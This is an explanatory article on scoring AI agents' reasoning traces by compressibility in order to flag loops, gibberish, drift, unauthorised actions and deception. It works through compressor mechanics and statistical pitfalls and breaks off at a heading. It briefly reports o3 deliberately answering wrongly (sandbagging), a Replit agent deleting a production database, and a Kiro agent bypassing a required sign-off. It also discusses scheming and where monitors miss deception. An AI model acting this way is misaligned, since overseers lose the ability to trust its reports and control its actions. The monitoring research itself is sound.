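# Using the Compressibility of AI Agents' Reasoning Traces to Flag Degraded or Deceptive Behaviour

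## What trace compressibility is and what it might reveal

Trace compressibility measures how far a file compressor, such as the program behind a .zip archive, can shrink the written record of an AI agent's run. Repetitive text shrinks more than text that keeps introducing new material, so the compressed size gives a rough score for redundancy. This score is usually given as the compression ratio, which is the compressed size divided by the original size. A ratio of 0.1 means the text shrank by nine tenths, and a ratio near 1 means it barely shrank. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) computes such a ratio for the visible reasoning of language models and treats low values as a sign of redundant text. The ratio might also help reveal some of the ways agents go wrong.

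Measuring a trace's compressibility uses a compressor only as a measuring tool and leaves the trace unchanged. It can be confused with "chain-of-thought compression", which usually means getting a model to reason in fewer words so that it costs less to run. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is about that kind of compression.

### Agents and their traces

An agent is essentially "a language model run in a loop" (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*). *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a step of that loop, in which the model writes some text, often including reasoning, and usually calls a tool such as a web search, a file editor or a command line. The tool's result or error message feeds into the next step, and the loop continues until the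 model submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools and keeps the loop going.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test in a program that handles dates. The agent writes, "The test expects 1 March and the function returns 3 January, so day and month are probably swapped." It searches the code for the function, reads the file, edits one line and runs the test, which passes. The sentences it writes are its chain of thought, and the list "search, read, edit, test" is its action log. The trace can be either one or both together. In a worse run, the agent edits the wrong line and then alternates between edit and test forty times, writing nearly the same sentence before each attempt.

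A benchmark would record that worse run as a fail, just as it would a run in which the agent deleted the test file. Kirgis and colleagues object to this loss of information. In their example, an agent that thinks about deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gets the same result as an agent that never considered it. The two differ in their chains of thought, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues more generally that monitoring the chain of thought for misbehaviour can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone. However, some providers hide their models' reasoning, which leaves an outside monitor with only the action log to score.

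### Redundancy, entropy and Kolmogorov complexity

Here are two invented passages of almost the same length.

> The test failed. I should check the date parser again.

> The test failed. The parser reads 03/01 as 3 January, but the input file uses American order. Line 42 hard-codes the day first. Swapping the two fields should fix it.

A compressor can store the opening of the first passage once and add an instruction to copy it twice. In the second passage, it can save only a little space, from common letters and short repeats. Meaning doesn't affect the result in either case. If line 42 puts the month first, the second passage is wrong but compresses just as well. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, likewise wrote that the semantic side of messages is "irrelevant to the engineering problem".

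Shannon's own measure is entropy, the average unpredictability of a source of messages. If outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy is the sum over all outcomes of p(x) · log₂(1/p(x)), in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 because its tosses are more predictable. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) restates Shannon's theorem that lossless compression, which allows the original to be recovered exactly, cannot average fewer bits than the entropy of the source. In the paper's tests, the common compressor gzip reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia text to 32.3% of its size and left random data at 100%.

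Entropy describes a source, though, and someone with a single trace often has no good description of its source. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, note that a source that can emit only two messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, however intricate the messages are. Kolmogorov complexity instead describes an individual text, as the length of the shortest computer program that prints the text and then stops.

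*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives two examples of strings with low Kolmogorov complexity. A one-line loop can print ten thousand 1s in a row, and a short program can print the first ten thousand digits of pi, even though they look random. Most strings can't be compressed much; by a counting argument, fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. The choice of programming language changes a string's complexity by at most a fixed amount, whatever the string. That amount hardly matters for very long strings but can matter a good deal for short ones.

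No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Running every possible program, shortest first, until one prints the text fails because some programs never stop, and no general test identifies them all in advance. No other method can work either. Suppose a program could compute the complexity of any text. A slightly longer program could then use it to go through all texts in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a chosen number of bits, set far larger than the first program's length. The longer program would be a description of that text much shorter than the text's complexity, which is a contradiction because complexity is the length of the shortest description.

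A compressor gives an upper bound on the true complexity of a file, because the compressed file and the decompressor together form a program that prints the original. The true complexity can't exceed their combined size, apart from a fixed overhead, but it can be far smaller. For example, gzip would barely compress the binary digits of pi, even though a short program can print them. Better methods lower the bound over time, but Grünwald and Vitányi explain that there is in general no way to tell whether the current bound is already close.

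A low ratio proves that the text is redundant, but a high ratio shows only that the compressor found no redundancy that it can detect. An agent that makes the same argument twenty times in different words may still produce a high ratio.

### Why a cheap score appeals

The main reason to use a measure as crude as compressibility is that agents produce more text than people will read by hand. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times across nine benchmarks and released logs totalling 2.5 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about 115,000 tokens per run.

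The standard alternative is to have a second language model read the traces. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) call any automated detector of patterns in logs a "scanner". Much of their guidance on language-model scanners is about reliability, including rerunning the scanner to check that it gives consistent results and revalidating the whole set-up whenever the underlying model changes. They also warn that these scanners can favour longer outputs, or outputs from models like themselves. A language-model monitor also costs more the more tokens it reads and writes, and Pramod and colleagues multiply that cost by averaging each suspicion score over repeated samples.

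A compressor with fixed settings returns the same number for the same bytes every time. It needs no prompt, human labels, second model or list of suspicious words. Not needing a word list is an advantage over simple text search. Dubois and colleagues matched phrases such as "not able" to find agents refusing a task, and missed refusals that were worded differently.

A fast monitor is not necessarily accurate. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a monitor that uses simple rules and no model calls. It took a median of 7 microseconds per trace, compared with 3.6 seconds of language-model time for the agent itself, but the test gave no good evidence that it picked out wrong answers. The sensible goal for a compression score is to help decide which traces deserve a closer look, and whether it can do even that depends on what the monitor is meant to detect.

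### Four separate targets

Degraded reasoning is text or action that is no longer useful because the model loops, writes gibberish or argues badly. Dubois and colleagues classify repetition, such as calling the same failed tool again and again, as "low level incoherence". They classify plans that don't match what the agent then does, and goals that change mid-task, as "high level incoherence". Only the low-level problems would obviously affect how well a trace compresses.

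Drift is a change over time in how an agent behaves on comparable tasks. Detecting it requires comparing a trace with earlier ones. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 documented incidents by the stage at which the interaction between person and agent broke down, and one of its three stages is "over time". *Agent Drift* (2026) studies drift directly and separates drift in meaning from drift in behaviour, although its figures come from simulated workflows, not deployed agents. Drift need not be harmful. For example, an update could change an agent's compression ratio simply by making the agent terser.

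Unauthorised goal pursuit means that the agent works towards a goal, or uses a method, that its user did not approve. Wang and colleagues describe two cases from 2025. In July, a coding agent from Replit deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on all changes. Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a required two-person sign-off and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly thirteen hours. A deletion can be one line in an otherwise ordinary action log, so it may have very little effect on how well the log compresses.

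Deceptive reasoning serves to mislead, or hides the real basis of an answer or action. Kirgis and colleagues cite a trace in which OpenAI's model o3 reasons that scoring too well on physics questions would bring a penalty, and concludes, "So we should intentionally answer incorrectly". Reward hacking means earning a high score through a flaw in the scoring. People often mention it alongside deception, but an agent can do it openly, for instance by copying a finished fix from a project's version history.

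Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. The Replit agent acted without permission and then reported that it had done so. The o3 sentence is fluent but deceptive in intent. A detector that caught every loop might still miss both.

### What each hypothesis predicts

Loops give the clearest prediction. The ratio should fall, because each pass round the loop adds length but hardly any new material. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that severe looping, which had faded as ordinary language models improved, came back with models trained to reason at length. It suggests that their training data, which is full of backtracking and reflection, makes looping more likely. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that some of these loops repeat the logic but not the wording, so methods that look for repeated word sequences miss them. For these loops, the ratio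 should fall less and may not fall at all.

Garbled text should raise the ratio, since compressors rely on patterns and random words have few. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* describes the open-weight models R1, R1-Zero and QwQ mixing nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning. How often this happens is less certain, as *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* found far less of it in R1 when it reran the experiment through a different hosting provider. Garbled text also isn't always random. The discussion in *the unintelligibility is ours*, on the forum LessWrong, gives the example "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from o3. A model that keeps reusing a small private vocabulary could produce nonsense that compresses better than normal English.

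A flag for degraded text should therefore respond to both unusually high and unusually low compressibility. Even then, it could miss a trace that loops in one half and turns to gibberish in the other, because the two halves could average out to a normal compression ratio.

When an agent drifts or takes unauthorised action, the compressibility of its traces would be expected to differ from its own past record, but whether it rises or falls depends on what changed. An agent that abandons a routine task for some project of its own might write more varied text than usual, which would compress less, or it might keep retrying one blocked action, which would produce repetitive text that compresses more.

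There is no agreement on whether deception should raise or lower the compression ratio. One argument for a higher ratio starts from *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), which examines whether an AI might perform well in training in order to gain power later. Such a "schemer" has to work out that playing along serves its long-term goal, and keep checking for chances to defect. If it writes down this extra reasoning, its trace contains material that an honest trace lacks. But Carlsmith is concerned with how the extra reasoning would burden the model in training and makes no claim about the statistics of text, so it is a guess that the ratio would rise. It is about as plausible that the ratio would fall, because a cover story may lean on stock phrases and repeated reassurance. Or the model may write nothing about its purpose, and the trace may look like any other. Anyone who tests the idea has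 to predict a direction in advance, because otherwise a difference either way will look like a success.

### The complexity of a trace and the complexity of a goal

*Scheming AIs* also contains "simplicity" arguments that are easy to misapply here, since they too appeal to Kolmogorov complexity. The reasoning is roughly that a very wide range of goals would give a model a motive to scheme, so a training process that favours simple models can pick a very simple goal from that range. A model that does not scheme needs a more specific goal, perhaps a complicated one, so training may lean towards schemers.

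Carlsmith separates two meanings of "simple" in this argument. One, taken from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, is the length of the code needed to write out the algorithm that a network's weights implement. The other is the number of parameters the network uses to encode that algorithm. He doubts that the effect is large in any case. He estimates that leaving the concept of honesty out of a model's goal would save at most about a millionth of the capacity of a trillion-parameter model, a figure he considers quite conservative, and he suspects that the drawbacks of the extra scheming outweigh this benefit.

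All of this concerns what is inside the model, whereas a compression ratio measures the text the model writes. For example, a competent plan for the simple goal of making as many paperclips as possible could fill hundreds of dense pages, and a model with intricate, well-meant values can still get stuck repeating one sentence.

A trace's complexity is formally linked to that of the model that produced it. The model, its input and the random choices made during generation together determine the trace, so the trace's Kolmogorov complexity cannot exceed their combined complexity by more than a constant. This bound is useless in practice because it is far larger than the trace itself. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up terabytes, while a long trace might take up half a megabyte. Even if schemers have simple goals and simple things compress well, it only follows that their goals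 compress well, not their traces.

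## How to compute the compressibility of a trace

The simplest way to score a trace is to save it as text, compress it with a standard tool such as zlib, and calculate the compression ratio. This takes one line of Python. The ratio depends on which kinds of repetition the compressor detects and which parts of the trace are included.

Two short action logs will serve as examples, with S for search, R for read, E for edit and T for test:

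> Looping log: ETETETETETETETET
>
> Varied log: SRSETRRESTTEERTS

Each log has 16 steps. An agent that keeps editing and testing without making progress would produce the looping log. The varied log has no obvious pattern.

### How DEFLATE shrinks text

The compressors zlib and gzip both use DEFLATE. This method replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies, then gives the most frequent symbols the shortest codes (Deutsch, 1996, *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3*).

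The encoder reads the text from left to right. At each position it takes the next three bytes (in plain English text, one byte is one character) and looks them up in a table of recent three-byte sequences. If the sequence is new, the encoder writes out its first byte unchanged, as a "literal", and moves on by one byte. If the sequence has occurred before, the encoder finds the longest earlier match for the text ahead and writes two numbers, the distance back to the match and the number of bytes to copy. A copy can be 3 to 258 bytes long and start up to 32,768 bytes back.

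A copy can include letters that the same copy has just written. For the looping log, the encoder writes E and T as literals, followed by a single pair, "go back 2, copy 14". The decoder copies the first E and T, then the E and T it has just written, and continues until it has copied 14 letters. In the varied log, no three-letter sequence occurs twice, so all 16 letters stay as literals.

DEFLATE then applies Huffman codes to this stream of literals, lengths and distances. If B makes up half of a text, A a quarter, and C and D an eighth each, writing B as 0, A as 10, C as 110 and D as 111 takes 1.75 bits per letter on average, while codes of equal length would take 2. No code is the beginning of another, so the decoder can tell where each one ends. The encoder can use a table of codes built into the specification, or fit a new table to each block of text and store it at the start of the block.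 A fitted table takes up space, so it only reduces the total size for longer texts.

With the built-in table, the looping log compresses to 39 bits: 3 for the block's header, 16 for the two literals, 13 for the copy instruction and 7 for an end marker. That rounds up to 5 bytes. The varied log takes 138 bits, which rounds up to 18 bytes, more than its original 16.

Deutsch writes that English text usually shrinks by a factor of 2.5 to 3, a compression ratio of about 0.33 to 0.4. Some of that saving comes from storing characters in fewer bits rather than from repeated phrases. A very long log of randomly chosen letters S, R, E and T would shrink to not much more than a quarter of its size, because two bits can distinguish four letters and the original file uses eight bits for each. A ratio of 0.3 would therefore be low for English prose but unremarkable for such a log.

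### What happens to very short and very long traces

Those byte counts exclude the headers and checksums that the zlib and gzip formats add. *ZLIB Compressed Data Format Specification version 3.3* (Deutsch and Gailly, 1996) specifies a 2-byte header and a 4-byte checksum. *GZIP file format specification version 4.3* (Deutsch, 1996) defines a wrapper that takes 18 bytes, or more if it includes the file's name. The looping log's compressed size therefore rises from 5 bytes to 11 in zlib's format, a ratio of 0.69, and to 23 in gzip's, a ratio of 1.44. By the gzip figure, a log that consists of one two-step cycle repeated eight times doesn't compress. zlib's *Technical Details* gives the extreme case, in which a single byte of input becomes twelve.

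Subtracting the fixed bytes leaves the larger part of the problem. A compressor begins each text with nothing to refer back to, so it compresses the opening badly, and the opening is most of a short trace. Delétang and colleagues cut their gigabyte of Wikipedia into pieces of 2,048 bytes and compressed each piece separately, counting gzip's header only once. On the same text, gzip's ratio rose from 32.3% to 48.1%, and the ratio for LZMA2, the compressor 7-Zip uses, rose from 23.0% to 50.0%. Comparing a short trace with a long one therefore needs a statistical correction for length.

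For long traces, the limit is the 32,768-byte window, usually called 32 KB. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) puts typical tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, at roughly four bytes of text per token, which makes the window about 8,000 tokens. The average run in Kapoor and colleagues' *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, at about 115,000 tokens, would fill it fourteen times. DEFLATE still catches a tight loop anywhere in such a run, because each pass only needs the previous pass to be within reach. But suppose an agent reads the same 40 KB file, makes a small edit, and reads the file again. By the time the second copy starts, the first copy's opening is already out of range, and the same holds for every line after it. The repeated file will compress about as well as a new one. (zlib's own search stops slightly earlier still, 262 bytes short of the full window.)

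Delétang and colleagues describe LZMA2's context as virtually infinite, so it is the safer choice if long-range repetition matters. zlib is adequate for loops a few sentences long.

The ratio also has a lower limit. One copy instruction in zlib's format covers at most 258 bytes and needs at least two bits, so the format cannot shrink data by more than a factor of 1,032. Once a loop makes up most of a trace, the ratio levels off and becomes a poor guide to how long the agent has been stuck.

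### Counting phrases with LZ78

An action log can be too short for a file compressor to be much use. An alternative is to split the log into distinct phrases with LZ78, a method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1978, and count them. *Information-computation trade-offs in non-linear transforms* (2025) defines each new LZ78 phrase as a phrase already seen plus one new symbol.

Take the looping log. E is new, so it becomes a phrase, and so does T. The next letter is E again, which is already a phrase, so the parser adds the following letter and gets ET. The next two letters are also ET, so it extends them to ETE. Carrying on in this way gives seven phrases:

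> E, T, ET, ETE, TE, TET, ETET

The varied log gives ten:

> S, R, SE, T, RR, E, ST, TE, ER, TS

An encoder stores each phrase as a pointer to the earlier phrase it extends, plus the new symbol. With two bits per action and the shortest whole-bit pointers, the looping log takes 28 bits and the varied one takes 45. Writing either log out in full takes 32 bits. For long inputs, the encoded total is roughly c log₂ c bits, where c is the number of phrases. *Universal Encryption of Individual Sequences Under Maximal Leakage* (2025) derives this and divides it by the length n to get a compression ratio, c log₂ c / n.

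The gap between seven and ten phrases is small because any 16-step log with four possible actions has between six and ten phrases. The varied log is at the maximum, but a perfectly regular log can reach it too. SRETSRETSRETSRET repeats one four-step cycle four times, and it also parses into ten phrases: S, R, E, T, SR, ET, SRE, TS, RE, and a leftover T. At this length, the phrase count can't be used to distinguish a four-step loop from a log with no pattern.

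The gap in phrase count between a repetitive log and a random one widens as logs get longer. A parser can't use the same phrase twice (except for a leftover at the end), and a log that alternates between E and T contains only two different strings of any given length. The phrases must therefore get longer, with two of length 1, two of length 2 and so on, so about 2√n phrases cover n steps. A random log of four actions can contain 4 strings of length 1, 16 of length 2 and 64 of length 3, so the parser keeps finding short new phrases for much longer, and the count grows roughly as n/log n. At 1,600 steps, the alternating log has 79 phrases, while the random log has more than 300.

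In *Pushdown Compression*, Albert, Mayordomo and colleagues (2007) prove the general version for a log that repeats any fixed unit. Their bound on the number of phrases is √(2ln), where l is the combined length of the unit and any non-repeating text before it, plus one. The bound grows with l, so a loop with a long unit takes more phrases to parse than a loop with a short one.

LZ78's dependence on unit length is a serious drawback for prose. When a paragraph recurs, LZ78 lengthens its stored phrases by only one character at a time, so it needs many repeats before it can encode the paragraph in a few large pieces. DEFLATE can copy up to 258 characters at once the first time the paragraph repeats. This makes DEFLATE better suited to text, while LZ78 is better suited to long lists of single-letter actions.

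A small change to a log can also greatly change its LZ78 phrase count. *Lempel-Ziv* (Lagarde and Perifel, 2017) constructs a sequence of about 8 million bits that parses into roughly 4,100 phrases, but into more than 200,000 when a single 0 is added to the front. The paper also proves that a sequence that compresses well enough to begin with will still compress after such a change. The 8-million-bit sequence is contrived, and an ordinary log is unlikely to behave so badly. Still, it makes sense to start every log at the same point, such as the first tool call after the user's request, so that an extra step at the front of some logs does not add noise.

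Phrase counts and zlib sizes usually rise and fall together, but they aren't interchangeable. *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (Zhang, Patel et al., 2024) uses both to rate the complexity of patterns from simple grid simulations, and describes its complexity measures as correlated but sensitive to different things.

### Code length under a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. This makes it possible to score a trace by how predictable it was:

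> code length = sum over all tokens of −log₂ p(token | earlier text)

A token with a probability of 50% adds 1 bit to the total, one at 99% adds about 0.01 bits, and one at 0.1% adds about 10 bits. Dividing the total by the trace's original size in bits gives a compression ratio, as with zlib.

The result is a compressed size because arithmetic coding can use the probabilities to compress the text into a file of almost exactly that length. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the share belonging to the token that occurs, then divides that share in the same way for the next token. If the first action is E, with probability 0.5, and the next is T, with probability 0.8, the remaining interval has width 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. After the last token, the width equals the product of all the probabilities. Any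 number inside that final interval identifies the whole text, and writing one down takes about log₂(1/width) bits. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so this matches the code length above to within a bit or two of rounding. A decoder with the same model can recover the text by repeating the divisions. Someone who only wants the score can skip the coding and add up the logarithms.

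Conversely, any compressor implies a set of predictions. If adding one word to a text makes the compressed file 4 bits longer and adding a different word instead makes it 20 bits longer, the compressor in effect gives them probabilities of 1 in 2⁴ and 1 in 2²⁰. Delétang and colleagues used gzip in this way to continue half-finished images. Its continuations were much noisier than those of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, as one would expect from a predictor that only looks for repeated strings.

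Chinchilla's largest version compressed the 2,048-byte pieces of Wikipedia to 8.3% of their size, while gzip compressed them to 48.1%. Most of that difference comes from what the model learned about spelling, grammar and facts in training, whereas gzip can use only the patterns it finds in the text it is compressing.

The choice of compressor matters when an agent repeats itself in different words. Suppose it writes "The parser swaps the day and the month", and a page later writes "So the date function is putting the month where the day belongs." zlib can reuse a few short strings such as "the month" and little else. A language model with the earlier sentence in its context can give higher probabilities to words like "month" and "day", so it may need fewer bits for the second sentence. The size of the saving in a real trace has to be measured, and the exact wording is still uncertain even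 when the idea is predictable.

Text can also have a low code length because it is conventional, even if it isn't repetitive. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* gives the example of a boilerplate notice, which takes few bits to encode even the first time it appears, and contrasts it with a product's serial number, which takes many. An agent that opens every run with "Let me start by exploring the repository" will score as predictable from the first line. Repetition can be isolated by computing a passage's code length twice, once with the earlier part of the trace as context and once on its own. The difference measures how much more predictable the earlier text made the passage.

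Scoring with a language model also requires choices that zlib doesn't. The score depends on the model, so every trace has to be scored with the same one. Models divide text into tokens differently, so bits per byte is a fairer unit than bits per token. The model's context length acts as its window. For a longer trace, one can slide the context along so that each token has as much preceding text as possible, or cut the trace into chunks, which takes much less compute but leaves the start of each chunk without any preceding text. Scores can also vary slightly from one run to the next, because numerical noise on parallel hardware can shift the model's probabilities.

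### Two-part codes

The ratios so far leave out the size of the language model itself. Delétang and colleagues also calculated the ratio with the model included in the compressed file. At two bytes per parameter, the largest Chinchilla model takes up 140 gigabytes, so including it when compressing one gigabyte of text raises the ratio from 8.3% to just over 14,000%.

That calculation is an example of a two-part code, the idea behind minimum description length (MDL). The total cost of a description is

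> L(model) + L(trace given the model)

and the best model is the one that makes the sum smallest. A richer model can shorten the second term but has to earn back its own size.

Writing out either of the two action logs step by step, with no model, takes 32 bits. A model of the form "repeat this unit" takes 4 bits for the unit's length and 2 bits for each action in it. The looping log needs 4 + 4 = 8 bits for the model and none for the data, because the model determines every step. For the varied log, the shortest unit that works is 15 steps long (the log's last step happens to match its first), so the model takes 34 bits and the plain list is shorter. If the agent broke out of its loop for one step, the looping log would need a correction of about 6 more bits, 4 for the position and 2 for the action. The total of about 14 bits is still far below 32, so "a loop with one exception" would still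 be a better description under MDL than "no pattern".

DEFLATE does something similar when it fits a Huffman table to a block. The table is the model, and the encoder writes it at the start of the block, which adds to the compressed size. A prequential code instead starts with an untrained model and updates it after each symbol. The decoder can make the same updates, so the encoder doesn't have to send the trained model. Delétang and colleagues note that such codes compress better with very large networks, but training the network during both encoding and decoding takes a lot of compute.

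Ranking traces under one fixed language model does not require the first term, because it is the same for every trace. The term is needed when fitting models to the traces themselves, for instance to decide whether an agent's logs are better described by one behavioural profile or five. Without it, the best model of a log would be a copy of the log, and every log would appear to compress to nothing.

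### Measuring the distance between two traces

All of the scores above describe one trace. The normalized compression distance (NCD) compares two, by testing whether compressing them together saves space. If C(x) is the compressed size of x and C(xy) is the compressed size of x followed by y, then

> NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

If two traces compress to 400 and 420 bytes separately and to 520 bytes when joined, adding the larger trace to the smaller one takes only 120 more bytes. Their normalized compression distance (NCD) is then 120/420, or 0.29. If the joined traces compress to 790 bytes instead, the smaller trace barely helps to compress the larger one, and the distance is 390/420, or 0.93. Identical texts should score close to 0 and unrelated texts close to 1, so NCD can be used to compare an agent's latest trace with its earlier ones.

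In *Clustering by Compression*, Cilibrasi and Vitányi explain the division with an example from genetics. Two mitochondrial genomes of 18,000 letters that differ in 9,000 places are very different, but two nuclear genomes of three billion letters that differ in 9,000 places are nearly identical. They also used NCD to sort 36 pieces of music into jazz, pop and classical, with six errors, without giving the program any information about music.

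The theory behind NCD assumes a "normal" compressor. One requirement is that a text joined to itself should compress to almost the same size as the text alone, and DEFLATE meets this only for texts that fit in its window. *Clustering with Compression for the Historian* reports a gzip distance of 0.97 between a text of about 39,000 words and itself, which would normally mean that the two had almost nothing in common. By the time gzip reached the second copy, the matching part of the first had dropped out of the window. *Common Pitfalls Using the Normalized Compression Distance* (2005) studied this effect in three kinds of compressor, and *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) gives the largest usable inputs as 32 KB for gzip and 450 KB for bzip2, with no limit for PPMZ, a slower statistical compressor. Most agent traces are well over gzip's limit. A larger window may not be enough, because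 *On Normalized Compression Distance and Large Malware* (2015) notes that most successful uses of NCD have been on fairly small files and questions whether existing compressors meet the theory's conditions on large ones. The distance from a trace to itself is quick to compute, and if it isn't close to zero, the other distances can't be trusted.

A different compressor may also capture more of a trace's structure. In *Text Distance from Nested and Hierarchical Repetitions*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an NCD from repeats that contain smaller repeats. It classified texts better than the gzip version when examples were scarce or came from unfamiliar sources. Agent logs have a lot of nested structure, since a retry may contain its own sequence of search, read and edit, but the paper's tests were on text classification.

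### Choosing what to compress

Reasoning text and action logs are best scored separately. A model that rewords the same thought before each attempt may have varied reasoning but a very repetitive action log. If both are in one file, the score will usually reflect mostly the reasoning, because there is so much more of it. Reasoning text is better for detecting verbal loops and gibberish, while action logs show what the agent did and remain available when a provider hides the reasoning. Tool-call logs tend to repeat formatting in every entry, such as the field names "tool", "path" and "arguments", so even a log of forty different calls will compress heavily. Replacing each type of call with a single letter, as in the examples above, removes that effect.

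Whether to score the whole trace or a sliding window depends on how local the problem is likely to be. For example, an agent might produce 90 KB of text with a normal ratio of 0.35, then get stuck and produce 10 KB that compresses to 0.02. The ratio for the whole trace would be about 0.32, which is close to normal. The ratio for a 10 KB sliding window would fall to 0.02 by the end, showing where the trouble started. Using windows of equal size also removes most of the effect of trace length. However, the window must be large enough to hold at least two passes of a loop, or the compressor won't detect the repetition. A whole-trace score is still useful for sparse repetition, such as an agent returning to the same dead end every fifty steps, provided the compressor can match text that far back.

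Raw tool calls are full of timestamps, process numbers and temporary file names. Like the serial number in the earlier example, they take many bits to encode and carry no information about what the agent is doing. An agent that runs the same failing test forty times produces forty different timestamps, which makes the loop look more varied than it was. It is sensible to replace such values with a fixed placeholder, much as Cilibrasi and Vitányi removed composers' names and titles from their music files before comparing them.

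Placeholders can remove too much information. If every file name becomes FILE, an agent that reads forty different files looks the same as one that reads a single file forty times. Numbering the placeholders (FILE1, FILE2) keeps that distinction while still removing irrelevant differences in spelling. In related work on ordinary text, Granados, Koroutchev and Rodríguez (2025) found that their compression-based clustering of strongly structured collections got worse as they progressively destroyed the texts' structure.

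Whether to include tool output is a harder decision. The model did not write it, and one long file listing can outweigh everything the model did write and push the model's earlier text out of zlib's window. These are good reasons to remove tool output when studying how the model is reasoning. But the output also shows whether the agent is making progress. Running a test forty times is normal if the error changes each time, but repeatedly getting the same error is a bad sign. One compromise is to replace each output with a short fingerprint, a code calculated from its contents, so that identical outputs get identical codes and a long output takes up no more space than a short one.

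The last choice is whether to score the trace alone or conditional on the prompt. A trace that keeps quoting the agent's instructions is redundant given the prompt, even if it quotes each sentence only once. zlib can account for this with a preset dictionary, which Deutsch and Gailly describe as text fed to the compressor first without producing any output. If the prompt is the dictionary, the encoder can copy from it, but only the trace counts towards the compressed size. The dictionary's identifier adds 4 bytes to the fixed overhead, and copies still can't reach back more than 32 KB. With a language model, the prompt goes at the start of the context, and the score is the sum of the code lengths of the trace's tokens only.

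Scoring a trace alone suits a search for loops, because it measures how far the trace repeats itself. The conditional score is better for comparing runs on different tasks, where one agent may have a longer, more detailed prompt to copy from than another. It also helps with runs under the same scaffold, whose traces may all repeat the same standard instructions. Cilibrasi and Vitányi caution that NCD reflects whichever shared feature is dominant, which may not be the one the analyst intended to measure. Two traces could therefore score as similar simply because both agents copied from the same system prompt.

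## How to correct for length, difficulty and writing style

A long trace usually has a lower compression ratio than a short one, even if neither contains a loop. Hard tasks tend to produce long traces, and they also produce more failures. A low ratio can therefore correlate with failure across a large set of runs without indicating whether a particular run is going badly.

### Why the ratio falls as a trace grows

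Part of the effect is the compressor's slow start, which weighs more on a short trace than on a long one. The rest comes from the text. An agent working on one bug keeps mentioning the same files, functions and error messages, so the later parts of its trace contain less that is new. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found a similar effect in news articles. The researchers joined 500 texts of each kind into one file before running gzip, so the slow start hardly mattered. Full articles, averaging 452 words, had a ratio of 0.38, while the first three sentences of the same articles had a ratio of 0.42. (The paper divides the original size by the compressed size, so these figures are the inverse of the published ones.)

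Correcting for length can also change which model looks repetitive. In the same tests, StableLM wrote the longest summaries and had the lowest ratio of the six models, 0.37, compared with 0.39 for Llama-2. The researchers then cut every text to the length of the shortest one for the same article. StableLM's ratio rose to 0.42 and Llama-2's fell to 0.34, perhaps because many of Llama-2's summaries opened with the same stock phrase.

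Length affects the compression ratio most in short texts. *FineZip* (2024) tested three standard compressors on datasets of increasing size and found that their compression ratios stayed roughly constant. zlib's ratio should level off fairly early, since it can only match text within the previous 32 KB. A difference between 2 KB and 20 KB therefore matters much more than one between 200 KB and 2 MB.

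### How difficulty can look like a signal

The same model gives longer answers to harder questions. In *Compress-Distill* (2026), a large Qwen model averaged 1,750 characters on easy arithmetic, where it got 99.0% right, and 18,734 characters on graduate-level science, where it got 68.2% right. The pattern also holds for agents. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) studied 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs. All 19 agents took more steps on the bugs that fewer agents could fix.

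Suppose an agent makes 100 runs on easy tasks, of which 80 pass, and 100 runs on hard tasks, of which 30 pass. A compression flag picks out traces with a low compression ratio. Because the hard tasks produce longer traces, it flags 90 of the hard runs and only 10 of the easy ones. At each difficulty level, flagged and unflagged runs pass at the same rate.

| Tasks | Flagged runs that pass | Unflagged runs that pass |
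|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 of 10 (80%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Hard | 27 of 90 (30%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| All | 35 of 100 (35%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |

Over all 200 runs, flagged runs pass 35% of the time and unflagged runs 75%, but the flag doesn't help predict whether a run will pass once you know whether its task is easy or hard. AUROC, the usual summary statistic, can also mislead when it is computed over all the runs. It is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, with ties counting half. The flag's AUROC for failure is 0.70 over all the runs but exactly 0.5, the value for guessing, within the easy tasks and within the hard tasks.

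Published comparisons often resemble the bottom row of the table. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, reported that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that failed runs were longer for every agent they studied, by 14.0% to 111.9%. Neither comparison holds the task fixed, so some or all of the extra length could come from the failed tasks needing longer runs anyway.

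### What remains when the problem is the same

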